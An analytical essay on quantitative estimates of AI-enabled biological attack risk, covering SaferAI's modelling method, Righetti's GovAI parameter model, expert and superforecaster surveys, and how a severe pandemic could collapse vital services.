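A laboratory trial measures only some of the factors that determine the yearly risk of an epidemic, so an assessor has to estimate the rest. Two works from 2025 try to do this with every assumption stated as a number. SaferAI developed a general method and tried it out on cyberattacks, while Righetti's GovAI report works through a single biological threat from start to finish.

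### SaferAI's six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each gave 560 combinations. They kept those that had happened before or seemed plausible, and those where AI would probably help most. They acknowledge that this favours familiar kinds of attack.

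In the second step, the team turns each scenario into a model with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage a successful attack would do. Estimating the number of attackers separately from their rate of attempts allows for AI drawing in new attackers as well as speeding up existing ones. The team also has to decide how finely to divide the stages. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But experts who are asked about small stages may each imagine a different attack, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

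The third step is to estimate the risk without AI from historical rates and past cases, and to have a specialist review the estimate. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

Next, the team chooses indicators of what an AI system can do. They consider uplift trials more comprehensive than benchmarks, but too expensive and too quickly outdated. They therefore use benchmarks that researchers accept, that still distinguish between models, and that resemble the stage being assessed.

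In the fifth step, experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how likely an attacker using an AI system would be to pass this stage if that task were the hardest the system could reliably do. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve that assessors can use to find a probability for any later model. The experts make their estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them. This can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so the team also tried having language models play five cybersecurity experts.

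Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates, taking all the values in each run from a single expert. This gives a range of possible yearly harm, with a probability for each part of the range.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover biological weapons, but two simplifications would make it less reliable there. First, their experts give ranges for the average outcome, which leaves out much of the harm from rare extreme events, and those events may account for most of the expected deaths from epidemics. Second, the method treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although the team expects more people to try when success becomes more likely. Righetti includes that connection, and it has a large effect on the result.

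### The six parameters

In the GovAI model of lone attackers, Righetti starts from a hypothetical trial result instead of a benchmark score. Righetti multiplies six parameters for each of three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM fields, and everyone else with enough money to try. The last column shows how much evidence Righetti thinks there is for each parameter.

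| Parameter | Without AI (PhDs / graduates / others) | With AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors: people in the group with enough money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged | High |
| Laboratory success: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Low |
| Operational success: share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside it | 65% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged | Medium |
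| Radicalisation: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Low |
| Escalation: chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | Unchanged | Low |
| Deaths: average toll if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged | High |

The estimate of the number of actors comes mostly from American education records. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant PhD in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 years' worth of graduates, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the estimate from the United States to the world. A working life lasts about 45 years, but the first multiplier is only 16 because fewer people took these degrees in the past and older graduates may have lost the relevant skills. The result is about 87,000 people, which the report rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after a comparison with private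 sources. The high rating is better justified for the education records than for the adjustments, and the 90% credible interval for PhDs runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Righetti found only one explicit estimate in earlier work, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance. Some experts interviewed for the GovAI report thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

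The yearly risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Using past terrorist plots and a forecasting survey, Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. Data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships serve as a rough check. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Together, these figures imply that the few who would persist for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' expected successes. AI could therefore raise the total most by helping people succeed before they would normally give up.

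The radicalisation estimate has the weakest evidence. Righetti counts people as trying if they put at least a month of effort into the project within the year. A review of past cases found about two in 30 years that looked comparable, which suggests a rate of around 0.01 per million graduates per year. Publicly known plots against US presidents suggest 0.1. Survey answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti suspected that some people had misread the question. The final estimate is 0.03, with a credible interval from 0.003 to 0.3.

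Public records probably miss many attempts, partly because police don't always publicise foiled plots. For one toxin, publicly known incidents in the United States imply about one case every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was more than ten a year. Governments may have better data, but they would still have trouble predicting the future rate because terrorists' choice of weapon changes with events and publicity.

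Estimates of operational success rest on loose comparisons, and estimates of escalation rest mostly on private conversations with experts. Righetti rates the evidence on deaths as high because researchers have studied natural epidemics extensively. That rating seems generous, since the average death toll depends so much on which historical data are used.

### The calculation

Righetti's main AI scenario begins with a trial that nobody has run, in which 100 science graduates spend three months trying to make a virus of a specified complexity. Half have the best available AI systems, in versions that don't refuse requests, and the other half have only the internet and AI systems from 2023. The scenario's first condition is that AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%, and that another group replicates the finding. The second is that AI helps graduates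 write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's red-team study.

In the model, 1% of 20 million graduates could do the laboratory work without AI, and 26% of those could overcome the other obstacles, which leaves 52,000 people. At 0.03 attempts a year per million capable people, there is about a 0.16% chance each year that one of them tries. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so graduates add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. With AI, 11% could do the laboratory work, which raises the number of capable graduates to 572,000, and the rate of attempts doubles. Their contribution rises to about 0.7 percentage points.

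The next table compares the results of doing this for all three groups with the published results, which come from 100,000 simulated runs. The ranges are 90% credible intervals.

| Result | Rounded inputs multiplied, without AI | Published, without AI | Rounded inputs multiplied, with AI | Published, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 124,000 | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 1.13 million | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
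| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.1% | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 4,000 | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

This arithmetic also confirms that the operational values are pass rates, although the report's summary tables label them "caught or otherwise stopped". If 65% of PhDs and 26% of everyone else failed at this point, about 306,000 people could carry out an attack without AI, more than three times the published figure. The tables also have smaller inconsistencies. One summary table has 33% where others have 26%, and the detailed table puts laboratory success for people without science degrees at 0.05% instead of 0.1%. Using 0.05% lowers the first total from 124,000 to about 98,000.

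### Why the death tolls differ by half

Multiplying gives a chance of an epidemic close to the published one, but death tolls twice as large as those published. The death tolls differ partly because the published results are medians, the middle values of all the simulated runs, and the product of two medians generally differs from the median of the products. Suppose that two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each has a median of 2, so multiplying the medians gives 4. But the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, and their median is 9. Averages of independent quantities do multiply. In this example, each quantity averages 4 and the products average 16.

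In the GovAI model, most of the gap arises because the figure of 2.5 million deaths is an average. Righetti assumes that deaths follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few very large values pull the average well above the median. If 90% of the distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million deaths, the average is about 2.7 million but the median is 1 million. Multiplying the chance of an epidemic by that median gives about 1,600 deaths a year without AI and 11,000 with it, much closer to the published 2,000 and 14,000.

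Expected harm normally means an average, which gives rare disasters their full weight. The published "expected deaths" are the median of many simulated expectations, and with results this lopsided the average would be higher. By the usual definition, the headline figures therefore understate the expected harm that the model implies, and they are not directly comparable with average yearly deaths from other causes.

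### How much comes from the trial?

The rise in graduates' success rate from 1% to 11% is the only changed input that comes directly from the hypothetical laboratory trial. The others are Righetti's judgements about what else would be true of such an AI system. Righetti doubles the success rate for PhDs to 40%, because the system would probably help them too, and multiplies the rate for people without science degrees by ten. The operational rate stays the same, so better attack plans don't change the estimate.

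In the AI scenario, the rate of attempts is also assumed to double for everyone except the PhDs, on the reasoning that more people will try something if they think it will work. That is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill could measure it. Without the doubling, the yearly chance in that scenario, calculated from the rounded inputs, would be about 40% lower.

Righetti's tests of the model also show how much the two effects depend on each other. If only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Researchers who measured skill very well but ignored motivation could therefore miss most of the increase.

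Extending the trial result from volunteers to the world's science graduates requires further assumptions. The volunteers would be paid for succeeding and would have three months to do it, while in the model most people who start such a project give up sooner. Applying the trial's 11% to all of them may overstate the effect, although those who persisted for longer than three months might do better than the volunteers. The scenario also assumes that no new safeguards limit these people's use of the AI system. Righetti chose this assumption to help decision-makers judge how much safeguards would be worth, so the result is not a forecast of the risk after a company adds them.

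The closest real experiment, the Active Site trial, found no sign of a 10-point rise. But it was too small to rule one out, because the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise of nearly 11 points. Its separate tasks were also less demanding than the continuous project in Righetti's scenario.

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold in the AI scenario, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not PhDs, the group the model assumes is most likely to try. Based on the rounded inputs, PhDs account for nearly three-quarters of the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI, while graduates account for about three-fifths of the chance with AI.

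A second scenario adds AI that could help design a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000. Nearly all of the additional expected deaths come from the assumption about severity, which a trial with novices would provide no evidence about.

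### What the reviewers thought

The six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed a draft first entered their own values into the model. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's output. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on this and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. They could revise their answers after seeing what the others had written.

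Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's:

| Result | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths without AI | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths with AI | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

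The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. A larger, separate survey avoided this problem by asking forecasters who had not seen the report.

The medians also don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite. One thought AI might have a stronger effect than others expected, while another wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". Three were reluctant to raise the rate of attempts in the AI scenario, one of them because they considered an increase "too speculative".

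The six experts' median estimate of how many capable people AI would create was 350,000, far below Righetti's 981,000. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The medians can rise by such different proportions because each can come from a different expert, so they need not be consistent with each other as one person's estimates should be.

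Uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for deaths. One reviewer reported losing track of their own opinion while working through the stages.

### Can anyone check the answer?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are better than verbal ones because they can be proven wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and no increase follows, researchers have to reconsider the model. A prediction of "significant" harm is consistent with almost any outcome. They also point out that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk.

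For biology, that limit is loose. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15%, which is Righetti's baseline, the probability of a decade without one would be 98.5%. If the yearly chance were seven times as high, at 1.05%, that probability would still be 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely help researchers tell the two risks apart, and by then the AI systems in question would be long out of date.

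Because of this problem, Anterola and colleagues declined in July 2026 to put a number on the risk of biological attacks, though their paper gives illustrative dollar estimates for cyberattacks, where there are more data. They found that there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attempts at biological attacks, that nobody has observed the success rate for a whole attack, and that the harm is hypothetical. They concluded that any estimates for the stages would be "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning expert beliefs that have not been updated on observed outcomes.

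They did describe the kind of limit they would want, which would take effect if a simulation showed AI multiplying the chance of a successful attack by more than an agreed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the results. The gains would also have to come at the hardest stages, but they lacked expert estimates for those stages.

Such estimates would need to cover the whole attack, treat each stage separately, start from an explicit baseline and be acceptable to different companies. Anterola and colleagues found no exercise that met all four requirements. RAND's red-team study had a baseline but scored whole plans rather than separate stages. Anthropic's trials covered more of the attack, but outsiders could not repeat them. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is trying to fill this gap, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

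Righetti accepts that some of the uncertainty may never go away, but argues that people will have to make decisions about AI anyway. When a company releases a model, or withholds it for safety reasons, it is implicitly judging whether the added risk is acceptable, even if it hasn't written down a figure. Writing the figures down lets a critic find the assumption they disagree with, change it and see whether the conclusion changes.

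This argument supports building the model more strongly than it supports trusting the output. A decision to release implies only that the risk is below some level, and the interval for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. Two people could accept every input and still disagree about whether to release, because one focused on the middle of that range and the other on the top.

Some of the inputs can be at least partly checked, even though the final number cannot. Education records provide a reasonable count of graduates. Larger laboratory trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, and police and intelligence agencies can look for failed attempts, which should be more common than epidemics. Righetti expects radicalisation to remain the hardest parameter to estimate. Because it affects the total so much, the yearly risk will remain very uncertain if only the trials improve.

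The numbers in the two works also serve different purposes. Anterola and colleagues want a limit that outsiders can audit and that an authority might one day enforce. A company could reasonably contest a limit that depended on private conversations and a guess about how many people would attempt mass murder. Righetti wants to know whether a particular trial result is worrying, and a rough answer is enough for that. The reviewers who thought the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% disagreed with Righetti about the numbers but, like Righetti, expected the risk to rise several-fold.

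## What do expert forecasts add?

Larger surveys of specialists and forecasters provide more independent estimates than the GovAI reviewers could. These surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two on AI and biology. One asked directly about the risk of an epidemic, and the other also asked participants to predict the result of a laboratory trial.

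### The 2025 study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 generalists for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The generalists were superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, think-tank researchers and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Among the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78% had doctorates. People who attend such workshops probably already think the danger is serious, so the expert group may lean towards concern.

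Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each supposing that language models had shown a particular ability in early 2026, and under further scenarios with safeguards in place. The experts' median answers included these:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
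| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a specified virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. That is mildly reassuring, because their careers don't depend on people worrying about biological weapons.

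The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how precisely the sample locates the median, and it can be fairly narrow even when forecasters disagree widely. A later survey by Parry and colleagues gives a better idea of the disagreement. They asked 77 forecasters almost the same question, and the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold increase that the 2025 experts associated with AI.

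Parry and colleagues' "human-caused" category also includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so part of their 0.3% is unrelated to attacks. The GovAI baseline of 0.15% covers only lone attackers and small groups, and it counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. The two figures describe different events, so they can't be used to check each other, even though they look close.

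### What a conditional forecast means

A conditional question asks how likely one event would be if another had happened. If E is the epidemic and C is the AI capability, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + P(not C) × P(E if not C)

Suppose someone accepts both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability, and gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving on time. They must then put the risk without it at about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is roughly 0.3%. Giving the capability more than a 20% chance would contradict the medians, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. (As with the GovAI reviewers, the group's medians need not be this consistent.) The 0.3% baseline is therefore partly a forecast of AI progress, and it should change when that progress is faster or slower than expected.

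Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other changes that would accompany the capability, rather than the effect of the capability itself. A model that matches the best virologists is probably better at many other things too, and competing models are probably not far behind. Although sandbags don't cause floods, a forecaster would similarly give a higher chance of flooding after hearing that a town had handed them out.

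Forecasts could instead understate how much safeguards help. For example, if governments made screening compulsory only after a frightening incident, a world with screening might have been more dangerous to begin with. A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but nobody can run one on whole societies or observe 2028 both with and without the capability.

### The capabilities arrived early

Most experts expected models to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

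Participants had therefore misjudged the timing of something only months away by about five years or more. This doesn't necessarily discredit their risk estimates, because people can be wrong about when something will happen and still be right about its consequences. If their conditional forecast was right, the figure to use is now 1.5% instead of the baseline.

That conclusion is premature, because people who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s probably imagined that the first to pass would be much more capable than o3. If the test was simply easier than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed, and 1.5% is too high. If they instead underestimated how fast AI would progress in general, their baseline was too low.

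The later survey is some evidence for the first explanation. Parry and colleagues asked their question after o3 had passed the threshold, and they counted outbreaks that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was still 0.3%. As a group, the participants did not answer as if the risk had risen fivefold, though some may not have known about o3's score, and they were a different mix of people from those in the earlier survey.

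### Forecasts with safeguards

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Experts gave the lower figure on the assumption that the leading models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and that major economies required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen both customers and orders. Because the forecast covers all these measures together, it does not show how much each would contribute.

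The first assumption already looks doubtful, because the open programming model roughly matched individual virologists on the same test. The 0.4% is best understood as the experts' view of what a fairly complete set of protections could achieve, not as a forecast for a world with only some of them.

### The Lugar survey

Experts have made forecasts like these before, and some of the deadlines have passed. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts. Eighty-five replied, including a former defence secretary and a former director of the CIA. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported their estimates of the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities":

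| Period | Median | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years | 10% | 19.7% | 0–89% |
| Next ten years | 20% | 32.6% | 0–100% |

No such attack happened in either period. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the nuclear, chemical or radiological attacks the survey covered happened either, and they call the experts' predictive record poor.

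This is fair for some of the experts. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year question put the chance of a biological attack at 97% or more, and they were plainly wrong. It is harsh on the median forecast of 20%, because an event with that chance fails to happen four times out of five. Booker and colleagues calculate that even if the average five-year forecast had been correct, there would have been a little over a 50% chance of three five-year periods passing without a biological attack. They compare this to flipping a coin, but it shows that the absence of attacks is only weak evidence against the forecasts. Even Lugar's most alarming claim, that the combined ten-year risk from all four kinds of weapon was as high as 70%, left a 30% chance of no attack, which is what happened.

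The survey's design is easier to criticise than its forecasts. Lugar did not define "numerous", so people could have argued about whether a small attack counted. Unusually many answers fell between 50% and 59%. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts had written 50%, which can mean "I don't know". The type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in answers. Nobody can tell what explained the rest, because the survey did not ask experts for their reasoning or a range around each estimate.

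Murray and colleagues use a newer procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts give a best guess and a range that reflects their uncertainty, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most of the documents that later cited it left the warning out. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected examples in an appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. One paper misreported the forecast of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as a forecast of an attack on the United States. A government library's blog reported that the likelihood of chemical, biological or radiological attacks would increase by 30 to 40%, but the survey had put the likelihood itself at about 30 to 40%. The 0.3% and 1.5% from the 2025 study could easily be misreported too, especially as readers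 may take "human-caused" to mean terrorism.

Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* also objected in 2005 that arms experts may naturally overstate risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and may bring them more funding. The same could be true of biosecurity experts, which is a good reason to include forecasters from outside the field.

### Rare events give little feedback

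A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback and what kind they get. Weather forecasters, who make a forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained, are particularly well calibrated.

Someone forecasting epidemics gets almost no feedback. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecast puts the risk five times as high. If an epidemic did happen, both forecasts would score almost as badly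 as possible. That would favour the higher forecast, but researchers still couldn't tell from one event whether the true risk had been 1.5% or 15%.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly and often. Their skill may carry over to rare disasters, since careful thinking about base rates helps with both, but their record does not prove it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, reports that participants thought some generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates. They left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

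### Predicting a trial

Researchers can get around the lack of feedback by asking forecasters a related question that will resolve soon. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about the Active Site trial. The table shows the actual share of novices who completed all three core tasks, alongside the median predictions of two of the groups.

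| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell in between. Superforecasters came closest on both figures, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They did better mostly because they expected few novices to succeed. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The trial found no significant effect, so the virologists, who were furthest off on the success rates, were arguably closer on the proportional effect of AI.

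Together, the two surveys suggest that forecasters expected models to pass a difficult virology test later than they did, and expected too much practical help from the models that had passed it. Forecasters may have made both mistakes because they thought test scores and usefulness in the laboratory were more closely connected than they are.

Being right about the trial also made little difference to people's estimates of the overall risk. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate on 12 questions about the trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Half of their answers were between 0.01% and 0.725%, so most of the disagreement must be about other things, such as how many people would attempt an attack or how far a disease would spread.

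Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable, given how little the trial could rule out.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change people's risk estimates. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. Recording these answers in advance makes it harder for people to explain away a worrying result. In the follow-up, forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 11% by 2030. The 2025 participants had badly misjudged the pace of progress, which is a reason for some suspicion of this forecast.

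### Agreement and accuracy

The best argument for surveys like these is that nobody knows enough to answer the question alone. A virologist knows what goes wrong in a laboratory but may know little about terrorists, and a terrorism scholar has the opposite problem. Combining their forecasts uses what each knows. Without the results, decision-makers would probably rely on fewer people, who had thought about the question less carefully.

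*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends an earlier set of forecasts as "probably the best that currently exist", while accepting that they are not necessarily correct. The forecasts came from a 2022 tournament in which about 170 people, roughly half of them superforecasters, made predictions about catastrophic risks, discussed them in groups and then revised them. The paper's assessment seems right, but the best available forecasts can still be poor. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters and biorisk experts in the same tournament differed by up to a factor of 100 on some biological questions. Few biorisk experts took part.

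Agreement would not settle the matter either. If each person's error has a part that everyone shares, of size b, and an independent part of typical size s, the average of n forecasts has

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Averaging the forecasts of 46 experts shrinks their independent errors to about a seventh of the typical size for one expert, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share. People who read the same papers and attend the same workshops will probably share many errors.

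The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (2012) describes a panel of security experts, over three-quarters of whom had worked in government. Seventy per cent of the panel thought another attack on the scale of 9/11 was likely in the United States by the end of 2011, and another 9% thought it was certain, but no such attack happened. The dozens of wrong forecasts were not independent mistakes, because everyone was answering the same question about the same event, quite possibly for the same reasons.

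This affects how to interpret the Active Site follow-up, in which forecasts of the risk moved noticeably closer together. Participants had seen both the trial's result and one another's predictions, so they may have learned from the evidence or simply moved towards the group.

Language models may soon make agreement even easier to produce. Some researchers already use them as simulated experts, as Murray's team did for cyberattacks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such estimates can be coherent and plausible but are unreliable in some respects. The paper also reports that workshop participants worried about the lack of evidence that the method works. Simulated experts running on the same model would probably share most of their errors, so adding more of them would increase n without reducing b.

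## When would a pandemic make society collapse?

Risk models such as Righetti's use death tolls from past epidemics, in which food, water and power mostly kept reaching people. Some biosecurity researchers think a worse pandemic could interrupt those supplies and lead to societal collapse, the lasting failure of the services and institutions that keep a population alive. AI could make such a pandemic more likely or more severe, but the argument for how it could cause collapse does not involve AI and is the same for natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics.

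### How absent workers could stop services

Governments can slow a dangerous disease by telling people to stay at home, but this works only while somebody keeps supplying those homes. That job falls to vital workers, who must work in person to keep food, water, power and other basic services running. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, argue that the loss of too many vital workers would bring down a whole society. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), describe a similar process and pay more attention to the links between services. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

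1. Vital workers stay away because they are ill, dying, in quarantine, caring for relatives or afraid of infection.
2. Services without enough staff begin to fail, and some households no longer receive food, water, heating or police protection.
3. Services that depend on the failing ones follow. For example, water treatment and telephone networks both need electricity.
4. People leave home to look for supplies. They catch and spread the disease, which keeps more workers away, and law and order weaken.

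The fourth step feeds back into the first, but that doesn't mean the process must run out of control. Absence would grow by the same arithmetic as an outbreak. If each absence causes an average of g further absences, then

total absence = initial absence ÷ (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. For example, if 15% of workers are absent at first and g is 0.5, absence levels off at 30%. If g is 1 or more, absence keeps growing until something else stops it.

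In reality, g would change as the crisis developed. A small shortage might cause almost no further absence, because colleagues could work longer hours and managers could postpone routine jobs. A large one might exhaust these options and push g above 1. Much of the disagreement about collapse is about whether this would happen, and at what level of absence. Gopal and colleagues write that "societies will collapse" if too many of these workers die or refuse to work, but their scenarios don't specify how many that would be.

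### Deaths from disease and deaths from lost services

If a pandemic stopped basic services, some people would die of the disease and others would die of hunger, unsafe water, cold, violence or illnesses that doctors could normally treat. The second group could include people who were never infected.

COVID-19 caused some harm of the second kind even though services survived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* says that millions of patients did not seek or did not receive treatment. Counts of excess deaths, which compare all deaths with the number expected in a normal year, usually include both kinds, so an assessor who adds a separate estimate for lost services to such a count may count some deaths twice.

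In a collapse, deaths from other causes could far outnumber deaths from infection. Gopal and colleagues claim that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would cause three billion people to starve. The number would depend on how long the loss lasted and how well people replaced what was lost or shared what remained. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that yields of major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year without industrial agriculture, before allowing for any shortage of farm workers. A fall of that size could cause famine, but the number of deaths would also depend on food stocks, trade and whether people ate crops that normally feed animals. The three billion figure is better read as an indication of the possible scale of starvation than as a forecast.

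The distinction also matters for policy, because a measure can reduce one kind of death and increase the other. Sending everyone home slows infection but would be disastrous if it included the people who run the water supply. Keeping those people at work without protection maintains the supply for a while but infects them.

### A fast scenario and a slow one

Gopal and colleagues describe two pandemics that could lead to collapse. In one, which they call "Wildfire", a visibly lethal disease spreads so easily that it infects most vital workers, even with the precautions now available to them and everyone else staying at home. The sequence above then happens quickly.

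They add that fear alone could cause collapse. Workers who believed they might carry a deadly disease home to their families could reasonably refuse to go in, even if their real risk was low and the number of cases was falling. A whole workforce might plausibly stay home for days or weeks, but months is harder to believe, because workers need food, water and wages too, and they would have more reason to return as supplies ran down. Managers and governments could also persuade them to return by offering protection, higher pay or better information. Fear therefore makes collapse possible at a lower level of infection, but it may also be easier to reverse than illness or death.

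In the "Stealth" scenario, a disease with few early symptoms infects most of humanity and causes disability or death years later. Vital workers would keep working at first because they would not know anything was wrong. Society would collapse if most of them became seriously ill before scientists found a treatment.

This version involves more speculation about behaviour. Gopal and colleagues say it is unclear how people would react on learning that they and almost everyone around them would probably fall ill, and suggest that people might cooperate or withdraw in despair. The delay before people fell ill could help, since it might give scientists years to find a treatment and employers years to train replacements. But someone would have to notice the disease early, and governments would have to act on a warning before anyone had visibly suffered.

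### The ALLFED study

Gopal and colleagues think that good enough protective equipment for vital workers could prevent collapse in the fast scenario. Mulhall's team tested whether the United States has enough of this equipment, in a study for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that plans how to feed people after global catastrophes, together with the Oxford Biosecurity Group. They compared the number of respirators that could reach vital workers quickly with the number those workers would need in the first three months. They counted only types that protect better than disposable masks, such as reusable rubber respirators and hoods supplied with filtered air.

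The team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, because most of the inputs were uncertain. These are the results from the 2025 version:

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14–48 million |
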